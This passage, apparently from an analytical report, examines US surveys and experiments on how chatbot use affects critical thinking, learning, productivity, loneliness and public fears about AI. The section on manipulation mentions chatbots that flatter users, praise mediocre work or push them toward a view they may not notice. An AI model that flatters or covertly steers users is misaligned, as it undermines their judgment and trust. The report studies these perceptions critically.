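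Some people surrendered much less than others. Participants who scored high on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, consulted the AI less often and overruled its wrong answers more often. People who already saw AI as an authority were much more likely to accept its wrong answers, which is relevant to the Elon survey because 56% of users there said that AI models are smarter than they are. But both results are correlations, so a third trait, such as experience with this kind of puzzle, might partly explain them.

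The researchers also point out that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Surrendering to a chatbot that is right half the time is a bad policy for anyone who would do better alone. But chatbots in ordinary use are right much more often, and as the formula shows, a person who trusts one blindly can end up with more correct answers than she would have reached herself, though she has no protection when it fails. These experiments therefore show that many people don't notice when a chatbot is wrong, but not that people who use chatbots make worse decisions overall.

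### Experiments on learning

Relying on a chatbot may hurt people's performance later, when they have to work without it. A good test measures people twice, once with AI and once without. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a field experiment that did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During math practice, some students had a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints but not the answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

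During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, who had books, and students with the tutoring version did 127% better. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than the students without AI, while the tutoring group did about the same as them despite its larger gains in practice. The ordinary chatbot had done the students' practice for them, whereas the tutoring version's hints mostly prevented the harm to exam results.

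This study covered one school and one subject, and it used early chatbots. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March, Stanford University researchers Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence about cause and effect. They concluded that AI clearly improves students' math practice, programming and writing while students have access to it, but that the effects are mixed when students then work without it. The tools also make learning easier and more pleasant, sometimes at the expense of deeper thinking. Tools that lead students through the reasoning looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

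According to the article *AI is in nearly every classroom*, an OECD report found that students' gains from AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once they lose access to it.

By November the number of strong studies had grown to 52, and *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, updated the review. In it, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand new material. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an article in the trade newspaper Education Week, Schwartz (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently.

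Even the strong studies are limited in scope. In March there were none of students in American schools, and in November there were five new ones. Much of the research that Fesler and her colleagues reviewed looked at people over 18, often in a single session of perhaps 20 minutes. A session that short can show that someone didn't learn a method, but not whether years of use weaken a habit of thinking that an adult already has, which was the subject of the Elon question about *retaining* critical thinking.

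The more positive summaries of the research deserve some suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that pool earlier results on AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Pooling weak studies doesn't correct their flaws. If many of the original experiments tested students who could still use the chatbot, the average will mostly reflect how well the chatbot does the work. The unanimous result is also a reason for caution because studies that tested students without AI had mixed results.

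The experiments support a narrower fear than the one in the Elon survey. People who let a chatbot do a task tend not to learn it, while people who ask a chatbot for an explanation may learn more than they would without it. The undergraduates in Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey seem to know the difference. They used AI in both ways, and they valued it for answering conceptual questions and making practice quizzes. Whether AI harms their thinking will depend a good deal on which use they choose when a deadline is close.

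### Feeling manipulated and changing one's mind

Besides weakening a person's own judgment through dependence, chatbots can steer it through manipulation. The 22% of users who have felt manipulated by an LLM may have meant different things, such as a chatbot that kept the conversation going, praised a mediocre poem or seemed to favor one side in politics. In January 2025, 23% of users said an LLM had made them feel flattered, about the same share as felt manipulated.

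Feeling manipulated is a poor guide to whether a person's opinions have changed. Users who notice a chatbot pushing them toward a view will often discount what it tells them. If the pushing is skillful enough, they won't notice it and so won't report it. The 22% therefore includes people who weren't influenced by a chatbot and leaves out those who were influenced without knowing it.

Persuasion also doesn't have to involve manipulation. People who know that a chatbot is arguing for a position can weigh its reasons, ask for the other side or end the conversation. Critical thinkers are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Persuasion becomes a problem for agency when the argument is false or one-sided and the listener can't tell. The experiments on faulty answers are a reason for concern here, because the people who most respect AI were the most likely to accept its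 mistakes.

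## The benefits users report

Rainie and Anderson also asked chatbot users whether AI had improved or worsened eight of their own abilities and traits. For each, at least twice as many users reported improvement as decline.

Liking a tool, believing that it has improved your abilities, and actually improving are three different things. A man who has Claude rewrite his cover letters may be delighted with the letters, and he may also think he writes better than he used to. To find out whether he does, someone would have to compare a letter he wrote alone last year with one he writes alone today.

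In January 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 76% of LLM users were satisfied with the models' overall performance, though most of these were only "somewhat" satisfied. In the same survey, 54% said that LLMs had improved their productivity, so at least 22% of users were satisfied without reporting a productivity gain.

### Better, worse or neither

The last column of this table contains everyone who reported neither improvement nor decline, including people who didn't know or didn't answer.

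| Ability or trait | Improved | Worsened | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% | 47% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% | 55% |
| Self-confidence | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Leadership | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% | 73% |

On average, 38% of users reported improvement, 7% reported decline and 55% reported neither. Motivation to learn was the only area in which a majority reported improvement. Rainie and Anderson write that most users say they have "benefited greatly from AI use", which is more than these answers support.

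The January 2025 survey had a similar question about six items. Between 35% and 46% of users answered that LLMs had not had much of an effect, and 6% to 9% didn't know, so most people in the last column probably noticed no real change. That survey also separated large improvements from small ones, and fewer than a third of the users who reported an improvement said "a lot". If the answers split the same way in 2026, only about one user in ten thinks AI has improved their critical thinking a lot.

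Creativity is the only item in both surveys. The share who said it had improved rose from 42% to 45%, but the margin of error for that change is about 6 points.

Some of the items are ambiguous. The man with the cover letters could truthfully say that AI has improved his written communication, because employers now receive better letters from him. Creativity has the same problem, since a chatbot can supply the ideas. Few users reported better leadership or social skills, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot because people mostly use them face to face. This may mean that many of the reported gains are in what people produce with AI, not in what they can do alone, but it may also mean that few people use chatbots for leadership or social problems.

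Motivation is a feeling, so people are better judges of it than of their own critical thinking. Someone who now looks forward to his Italian lessons with Gemini surely knows that he does, but he may not know how much Italian he has learned or whether he would keep studying without it. The Turkish high school students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice and worse in the exam, so enthusiasm and good practice results can both be poor measures of learning.

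The same caution applies to the survey's most positive result, the 88% of users who said they learn something new from chatbots. That is easy to do, since a recipe or a baseball score counts as something new, and so does a false statement the user believes. The survey also found that 77% use chatbots for informal learning, so at least 11% learn new things from them without using them for that purpose, perhaps while shopping or planning a trip.

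### Emotions

Rainie and Anderson gave users a list of emotions and asked how often they felt each one about AI. More users answered "always" or "very often" for the positive emotions (45% for curious, 32% for smart, 28% for optimistic and 23% for empowered) than for the negative ones (13% for anxious, 9% for threatened, 7% for obsolete and 5% for useless).

People can be curious about something that worries them, so curiosity doesn't necessarily mean approval. No other positive emotion was frequent for more than a third of users. The report's heading describes these as emotions "while using AI", but its text describes them as emotions people have when they think about AI. A nurse might feel smart while using ChatGPT and anxious when she reads about its effect on hospitals, and her answer wouldn't show which she had in mind.

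"Obsolete" and "useless" are the words most relevant to purpose, and especially to mattering. Very few users often feel either, which suggests that AI has not yet damaged most users' sense of being needed. But the 5% excludes users who feel useless only occasionally, and people who don't use AI, such as an illustrator who lost her clients to it and refuses to use it. These figures are also hard to compare with the 51% who had felt lazy, which almost certainly includes people who rarely felt that way.

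### Help with major decisions

Many users said that an LLM had played a role in an important part of their lives. The Center asked a similar question in January 2025, so the formula for comparing surveys can be used to check for changes. The last column assumes the January 2025 design effect of 1.37 for both surveys.

| Answer | January 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change needed to rule out chance |
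|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a medical condition | 37% | 49% | +12 | 6.0 |
| Helped upgrade job skills | 41% | 44% | +3 | 6.1 |
| Helped with a job or career change | 28% | 34% or 31% | +6 or +3 | 5.6 |
| Helped with a major financial decision | 25% | 29% | +4 | 5.4 |
| Helped choose where to live | 18% | 17% | −1 | 4.7 |
| AI models are smarter than I am | 49% | 56% | +7 | 6.1 |

Only the rise in medical help and the rise in the share who think AI is smarter than they are clearly exceed sampling error, the first by a wide margin and the second by a narrow one. The result for career changes depends on which published figure is right. With the 34% in the report, the change would just exceed sampling error, but with the 31% on Rainie and Anderson's web page, it would fall well short. The 2025 question was also broader, because it covered "seeking or changing jobs" and many people look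 for a job without changing careers.

Chance doesn't explain the 12-point rise, but part of it could come from the change in who was surveyed, since the 2025 figure includes occasional users and the 2026 figure covers only weekly ones. Suppose a quarter of the 2025 users had not used an LLM in the previous week, and only 20% of that quarter had ever had medical help from one. Then 43% of the 2025 weekly users must have had such help, and the rise among weekly users would be about half as large.

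The change in who counted as a user can't easily explain the whole rise, though, because it should have raised the other shares too, and they moved much less. Calculating the figures for all adults also avoids most of the problem. In January 2025, 52% of adults used LLMs, and 37% of those users had received medical help from one, or about 19% of all adults. By May 2026, 65% used LLMs, and 49% of those users had received medical help from one, or about 32% of all adults. The rise is 13 points, and the margin of error is about 4.

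Another poll supports the size of the 2026 figure. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, 22% because they were free or cheap, and 18% to get information about something they were uncomfortable discussing. Pew's question was broader than Elon's, so its figure should have been clearly higher. The small difference is consistent with the pattern that Elon's surveys count more people as chatbot users than Pew's do.

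The growth in medical help was part of a wider move toward practical uses. Between the Center's two surveys, the share of users who research products with LLMs rose from 57% to 76%, and the share who use them for informal learning rose from 68% to 77%. The share who use them for entertainment fell from 60% to 52%. All three changes are larger than chance would explain.

An LLM that "played a role" may have helped only a little. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked in January 2025 whether the role was major or minor, 9% of users said major and 29% said minor for medical conditions. Minor roles were also about two to three times as common as major ones in the other areas. The figure for choosing a home was low, at 17%, but many users had no reason to move, so the share must have been higher among those who did.

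None of these figures shows that the help was good. In the Pew survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. These ratings measure satisfaction with the information, and a woman whose chatbot tells her that her headaches come from stress may find the answer helpful even if the real cause is her blood pressure. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare such answers with what doctors later found, or compare the health of people who did and didn't consult a chatbot.

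### Smarter models and better ideas

When the Center first asked users to compare themselves with LLMs, 26% thought the models were "a lot" smarter, 23% a little smarter, 18% about as smart and 20% less smart, and 14% didn't know. The models improved a great deal over the next 16 months, so part of the rise to 56% may reflect real gains in their abilities.

People can mean several things by "smarter". Someone who thinks Gemini is smarter because it knows tax law may still trust her own judgment about whether to sell her house. The answers about ideas suggest that many users make such a distinction. Only 8% said chatbots have better ideas than they do "much of the time", while 31% said "some of the time" and 30% "at least a small amount of the time".

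Those shares add up to four points less than Rainie and Anderson's total of 73%. Even if all four missing points belonged to "much of the time", that group would be 12% of users. So at least 44% of users think AI is smarter than they are but don't think it has better ideas much of the time.

O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes an experiment that found a similar difference between ideas and results. Harvard Business School researchers studied 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everybody equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the tasks, workers whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts in it. A worker who compared only the ideas might have concluded that AI had made non-experts as capable as experts.

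### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025, METR tested whether people can tell how much AI helps them. Dubach summarizes the trial in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

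People make this mistake easily because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. A developer who fixes a bug with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The trial replaced that guess with a comparison between many tasks. The users in the Elon survey had no such comparison, so to answer whether AI had improved their decisions, they had to guess how well they would have decided over the same months without a chatbot.

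The trial was small, and its participants were experts using tools from the first half of 2025. It shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts them, but it can't show how often a nurse or a student is wrong about AI's effect on their creativity.

METR's later work has made the slowdown finding out of date. In August 2025 it began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but in February it reported that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small. For example, if ten developers save 40% of their time with AI and ten others save nothing, the true average is 20%. If five of the first ten refuse to take part, the measured average falls to about 13%.

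METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The refusals show how much developers like these tools, but are weaker evidence that the tools save time, since the developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

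METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in two hours instead of two days, but if she would never have bothered to build it without AI, her work may be only slightly more valuable. The workers reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly. These figures are also self-reported, and they require a harder estimate than the one the developers got wrong.

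Some measurements of finished software are less encouraging. O'Reilly's article cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated tests and releases that the company ran for software developers. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% fewer changes to the main version of its code. The share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A programmer could honestly report writing much more code with AI while her team finished no more software. The analysis had no randomly chosen comparison group, so AI may not have caused the declines.

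### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured AI's effects by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most weren't using AI for company, and 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. In their written answers, some participants said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot.

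This is better evidence than the earlier trials that ordinary chatbot use can reduce contact between people, because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI. It also supports the idea that asking a chatbot for help can take away a reason to talk to someone. However, the effect on loneliness was modest, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, so some may have deliberately spent the time with friends.

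The experiment doesn't directly contradict the 18% of users who said that AI had improved their social skills, since someone can learn from ChatGPT how to apologize well and still see fewer people. But it does show what that person could miss when judging AI's effect on themselves. Loneliness was also self-reported, but participants only had to describe how they felt, and Zhao and colleagues could work out AI's effect by comparing the groups.

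Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The result is also a correlation, and people who are already doing well may find it easier to use a chatbot deliberately.

### Who benefits at work

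Workplace surveys show similar optimism, along with large differences between workers. In organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it has improved their productivity, but only 16% called the effect extremely positive. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most say their mental effort hasn't changed. These surveys cover only part of the use that the Elon respondents were describing, since 55% of the ChatGPT users in the Elon survey used it strictly for personal reasons.

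In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (October 2026), Jones reported that employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative, but that they are also more likely to have good jobs already. His figures come from a survey of more than 17,000 workers. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) defines a "quality job" by fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. Of employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have such a job, compared with 32% of those who never use it.

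AI could improve people's jobs, or people with better jobs could be more likely to get AI. The published figures allow a rough test. According to Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 28% of employees use AI at least weekly and 54% haven't used it at work, which leaves 18% who use it less often. Since 41% of all workers have quality jobs, the share x among occasional users follows from

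0.28 × 52 + 0.54 × 32 + 0.18 × x = 41

which gives x = 51%. Occasional users are therefore about as likely to have a quality job as weekly users. If AI were making jobs better, people who used it every week should be clearly ahead. It is more likely that well-paid office jobs are both better to begin with and easier to do with AI. Gallup could test this more directly, because over 11,000 people answered in both years of the study. It could check whether their jobs improved after they started using AI.

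Lazer and colleagues found the same inequality in time saved. In their survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree saved an hour or more a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. Most of that gap exists because more of the first group use AI for work at least monthly (74%, compared with 30% of the second). Among those users, about 80% of people with a graduate degree and about 67% of high school graduates save an hour or more. Training may also help. Of users whose employer had formally trained them, 83% saved at least an hour, compared with 67% of other users, although employers may train the people whose work suits AI best.

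AI can save workers time without shortening their workday. At workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and his colleagues that their employer has expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. A paralegal who drafts contracts in half the time may be right that AI has made her more productive, yet still work the same hours and draft twice as many contracts.

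## Why people report gains and still fear for society

In the Elon survey, LLM users reported more improvement than decline in every ability listed, while most adults expected AI to weaken human bonds and undermine purpose. These results seem odd together, but a paralegal who works faster with a chatbot can also believe that AI will be bad for the country. The simplest explanation for the results would be that satisfied users reported the gains and fearful non-users expected the harms.

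### Fear among the users

The published figures show that many weekly users share the fears for society. Even if all of the 35% of adults who aren't weekly users feared for human bonds, at least (69 − 35) ÷ 65, or 52%, of weekly users would have to fear for them too. For purpose, the same calculation gives (64 − 35) ÷ 65, or 45%. The true shares are almost certainly higher, since some less frequent users and non-users must be optimists.

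In its October 2026 survey on work, the Imagining the Digital Future Center gave separate results for people who had used an LLM in the previous week. They differ little from those for all adults, but that comparison hides part of the difference, because recent users are also most of "all adults". If they again made up 65% of the public, the results for everyone else follow from

everyone else = (all adults − 0.65 × recent users) ÷ 0.35

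| Expectation | All adults | Recent users | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 83% | 80% | 89% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 68% | 65% | 74% |
| People will lose purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful | 65% | 61% | 72% |
| AI will make it harder for workers to flourish | 34% | 30% | 41% |

Rounding alone could move the estimates in the last column by about two points. Recent users are roughly 10 points less pessimistic than other people, but large majorities of them still expect lost jobs and poor pay. If the gap was also about 10 points in the May survey, about 65% of weekly users expected weaker bonds and about 60% chose the pessimistic statement about purpose.

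People can use AI without benefiting from it. Of the users in the May survey, 88% said they learn new things from chatbots, so at least 40% (52 + 88 − 100) both learn from them and expect them to weaken human bonds. But only 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn, and by the same calculation, as few as 4% might both report that gain and expect weaker bonds. The fearful users could in principle be mostly those who gained little. Rainie and Anderson have the individual answers needed to check this.

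### Heavy users and everyone else

People who use AI often are more optimistic about its effect on society. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the research organization NORC interviewed 1,090 adults in November 2025 and asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 66% said better and 31% said worse. Weekly users were almost evenly divided, at 50% and 47%. Occasional users (30% and 63%) were nearly as pessimistic as people who never used it (19% and 65%).

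The difference also depends on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of a random panel of 1,320 adults in June and July. Heavy users had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often. Each cell gives the share expecting a positive effect over the next ten years, then the share expecting a negative one.

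| Effect of AI on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 9% / 54% | 14% / 40% | 29% / 29% |
| Education and skills | 14% / 49% | 23% / 42% | 44% / 31% |
| Employment and jobs | 7% / 58% | 10% / 59% | 16% / 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% / 68% | 6% / 69% | 7% / 69% |

The margin of error is about 8 points for non-users and 6 for heavy users. Heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about education, where many of them have seen AI help, but they are just as worried about jobs and privacy. The subject closest to the Elon fears was mental health and well-being, which the center covered only in its spring wave. In that wave, 45% of heavy users and 47% of non-users expected a negative effect.

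The gap looks widest in the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which announced an online poll that Morning Consult ran on May 27–30. The 18% of adults who use AI several times a day differed from the public by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. For instance, 43% of them would be more likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches or ads, compared with 17% of all adults. Excluding these heavy users lowers the 17% to about 11%.

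But the published results are mostly about trust and politics, and none concerns bonds or purpose. The group of heavy users is also only about 270 people, and it would make up little more than a quarter of the Elon survey's weekly users. Heavy users could therefore be enthusiastic while most other weekly users are afraid. The network also has an interest in the subject, since the sponsors of its annual gala include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

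Optimists may be quicker to take up AI, so lower fear among users wouldn't show that use made them less afraid. If using AI reduced fear, opinion should have improved as use spread, but Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. This isn't conclusive, because bad news about AI could have outweighed the effect of experience. Greater use doesn't go with less fear across age groups either. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, yet the younger group was more likely to expect AI to harm society (48% against 35%).

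### Gains and fears about different things

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing answers on different subjects. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the full results of that February survey, shows how chatbot users thought the tools affected them. On productivity, 61% said chatbots help and 9% said they hurt. The figures for being informed were similar (58% and 10%). On happiness, only 16% said they help and 9% said they hurt, and on relationships slightly more people reported harm than help.

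A smaller poll also found that few people felt more connected to others because of chatbots. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) reports that 10% of 504 adults felt more connected and 16% felt less so. About a quarter had never used a chatbot. Among the rest, the shares were roughly 14% and 22%, and most noticed no change.

People report hardly any benefit from AI to their relationships, so fearing that it will weaken human bonds hardly contradicts the gains they do report. For example, someone can be grateful for AI's help with their taxes and still think it will lead people to see less of each other.

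Thinking is different because the two sets of answers are about nearly the same thing. Among users in the Elon survey, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had worsened it, while 55% of adults weren't confident that other people will keep the ability. Answers about creativity conflict in a similar way. Far more users reported improvement than decline, but *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), Project Liberty Institute's report on a survey with SSRS, found that majorities took a negative view of AI's effect on people's ability to think creatively.

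### Judging oneself more kindly than other people

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) that people expect media messages to influence others more than themselves. Psychologists have found that people also tend to rate their own abilities above average and their own risks below average. People with these tendencies might think that they use ChatGPT sensibly while everyone else lets it think for them.

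Pew's February survey is the best test because it asked the same 5,119 people to rate, on the same scale, AI's effect on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues give the results by group. Each cell again shows the positive share followed by the negative share.

| Group | Effect on me personally | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 23% / 31% | 16% / 40% |
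| Men | 29% / 27% | 22% / 36% |
| Women | 17% / 33% | 11% / 43% |
| Under 30 | 20% / 37% | 14% / 48% |
| Lower income | 17% / 32% | 14% / 40% |
| Upper income | 34% / 24% | 23% / 33% |

Every group was more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves, as the third-person effect predicts. Overall, 40% of adults expected AI to harm society and 31% expected it to harm them personally, so at least 9% expected harm to society but not to themselves. But more adults expected AI to harm them personally than to help them. Only upper-income adults clearly expected to gain while society lost. They may be right, because they are more likely to have jobs where AI saves time.

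Quinnipiac found even more pessimism about personal life. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 53% of adults said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% said more good than harm. The figures were almost the same in March, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). With no middle answer, both shares are higher than Pew's, but the ratio of pessimists to optimists is similar, at about 1.6 in Quinnipiac's September poll and 1.3 in Pew's personal question, compared with 2.5 in Pew's question about society.

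If self-flattery were the main reason for the gap between personal and social forecasts, most people would expect to avoid harm from AI. They don't, so these polls weaken that explanation considerably, though self-flattery may still explain part of the gap.

Even that part need not be bias. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who expects fewer jobs will be right, and so will nine out of ten workers who think their own job is safe. In the spring wave of the Annenberg survey, 29% of adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, 41% didn't, and 30% weren't working. People who aren't working, such as retirees, can worry about employment in general without underestimating the risk to themselves.

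The October work survey has another pair of answers that can both be true, though they seem inconsistent. Among workers, 40% were highly confident that they will control their career path, while 52% of all adults agreed that AI will leave most workers with little control over their futures. If only the confident 40% turned out to have control, both groups would be right. Bias is certain only when the answers can't all be true, as with the students who reported more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves.

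The Elon questions add little support for the third-person effect. More people were pessimistic about "our" purpose (64%), which includes their own, than lacked confidence in other people's (46%). If people were flattering themselves, the opposite should have happened, although the forced choice probably explains most of the difference.

### A gain for each person and a loss for the group

Using a chatbot can also benefit each person but leave the whole group worse off. Suppose the ten members of a team used to ask each other for help. Anyone who switches to a chatbot gains 5 points from faster answers. But each switch also means fewer conversations, so people know less about each other's work and trust each other less, which lowers all ten members' scores by 1 point each.

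For Ana, one of the ten, the outcome depends on how many colleagues have switched:

| Colleagues using the chatbot | Ana doesn't use it | Ana uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | −9 | −5 |

Ana and everyone else are each 4 points better off using the chatbot, whatever the others do. But when all ten use it, each ends up at −5, worse off than when nobody did. This happens whenever the gain to the user (5) is larger than her own share of the harm (1) but smaller than the harm to the whole group (10).

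Ana could honestly tell a pollster that the chatbot helps her, because without it she would be at −9, and also that AI will weaken her team. She wouldn't be flattering herself or exaggerating her gains.

Some evidence suggests that harms like these exist. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a Harvard Business Review article about a survey of more than a thousand desk workers. The more they turned to AI instead of a teammate, the more their trust and coordination seemed to decline, by 20% or more according to Werdmuller. But people on unfriendly teams have good reason to prefer a chatbot, so the distrust may have come first.

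The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, is an imperfect match for the example. Ana would lose by quitting alone, but the participants became less lonely even though most people around them presumably kept using AI. Two weeks after they went back to AI, the effect on loneliness was if anything larger (a coefficient of −0.16, compared with −0.10 at the end of the two weeks without it). AI use seems to have been making the users themselves lonelier without their noticing. Quitting may also have lost them time or convenience that mattered more, and the friends they saw more often may have benefited too, which the experiment didn't measure.

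Such a loss is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. A woman asked whether chatbots affect her friendships will probably think of those rare conversations and forget that she asked a chatbot for a recipe she would once have got from her aunt.

The surveys don't show that people reason about AI as a collective problem, though the Annenberg figures are consistent with it. Of heavy users, 63% said the government has done too little to regulate AI, close to the 71% of non-users. People who like a product but dislike its effects on society would probably want rules for everyone. But these users could equally have been thinking of scams or weapons. Asking users whether they would prefer a world where everybody, themselves included, used chatbots less would be a better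 test.

### If the reported gains are too high

People can overestimate how much AI helps them, like the programmers who wrongly thought it had sped them up. If many users have made the same mistake, the gap between their personal gains and their fears for society is smaller than their reports suggest.

On critical thinking, 42% of users reported improvement and 8% reported decline. If the mistaken users had in fact stayed the same, about four in five of those reporting improvement (34 of the 42 points) would have to be mistaken to erase that lead. If they had become worse, as those programmers became slower, two in five would be enough. Either would be a lot of error, but nobody has tested these users' thinking.

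Some of the reported lead also depends on which organization ran the survey. Similar shares of users told Pew and the Center that AI helped their creativity (43% and 45%). But 22% of Pew's users said chatbots hurt it, compared with 8% of the Center's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Pew asked whether using chatbots "helps or hurts" how creative people are, while the Center asked whether AI had improved or worsened their creativity. People may find it easier to admit that a tool hinders them than that they have become less creative.

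In Pew's survey, 74% of users said chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness, so they weren't rating everything highly out of general enthusiasm, either. And exaggeration could explain only the reported gains. If a woman overestimates how much Claude has improved her writing, that doesn't explain why she fears for society.

### Gains now and harms later

A difference in timing fits the survey results best. Users described benefits they had already received, while the questions about bonds, purpose and critical thinking were about the future. Rainie and Anderson found that 18% of adults think AI already heavily influences their daily routine, and another 45% expect it to within five years. A bookkeeper who saves an hour a day with Gemini may reasonably expect a later version to take her job.

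This explanation also accounts for the Pew result that counts against self-flattery. Chatbot users are mostly positive about what the tools do for them now, but when Pew asked adults about the next 20 years, more expected personal harm than personal good. Pew also put the second question to people who don't use chatbots, who are probably gloomier. But adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect personal harm, and two-thirds of them use chatbots.

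Timing can't be the whole explanation, because many people already think AI is bad for society. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good. Gallup also asked its question in the present tense, but offered a middle answer. 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm, so at most 9% said it does more good.

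None of these pollsters separated the two influences. A pollster could do so by asking the same users about one ability, such as critical thinking, as it is now and as they expect it to be in five years, both in themselves and in other people. If users were positive about themselves and negative about others at both dates, self-flattery would be the better explanation. If they were content with everyone's thinking today but worried about everyone's in five years, including their own, timing would be the better explanation.

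## Which institutions people expect to help

Many Americans believe the worst effects of AI are still to come, which would give people some time to prepare. Rainie and Anderson asked U.S. adults which institutions could help people adapt as AI gains influence. The question followed up on the Center's April 2026 expert report, whose main claim was that individuals can't adapt well on their own.

### Coping and having a say

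The Imagining the Digital Future Center's definition of resilience covers institutions as well as people, but the Center began with a more personal one. Its questionnaire for experts, reproduced in *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, describes resilience as qualities within people that lead them to make timely adjustments to change. It lists eight areas, including emotional steadiness, a sense of self and purpose, cooperation with others, the ability to tell fact from fiction, and flexibility about careers. In principle, a person could work on all of these without an institution's help.

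One contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's April report distinguished "adaptive resilience", staying functional under pressure, from "agency-based resilience", the ability to judge, challenge and change the conditions one is adapting to. For example, a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her shifts at a day's notice can adapt by finding a neighbor to mind her children. But to learn why the software gave her those shifts and get them changed, she needs a manager who can overrule it or a law that entitles her to an explanation.

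### How people might give up agency gradually

The experts worried most about loss of agency. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's news release, Anderson described the danger as a "cumulative reallocation of human agency" rather than a single catastrophe. It would continue until people and institutions found it hard to question or even notice what had changed.

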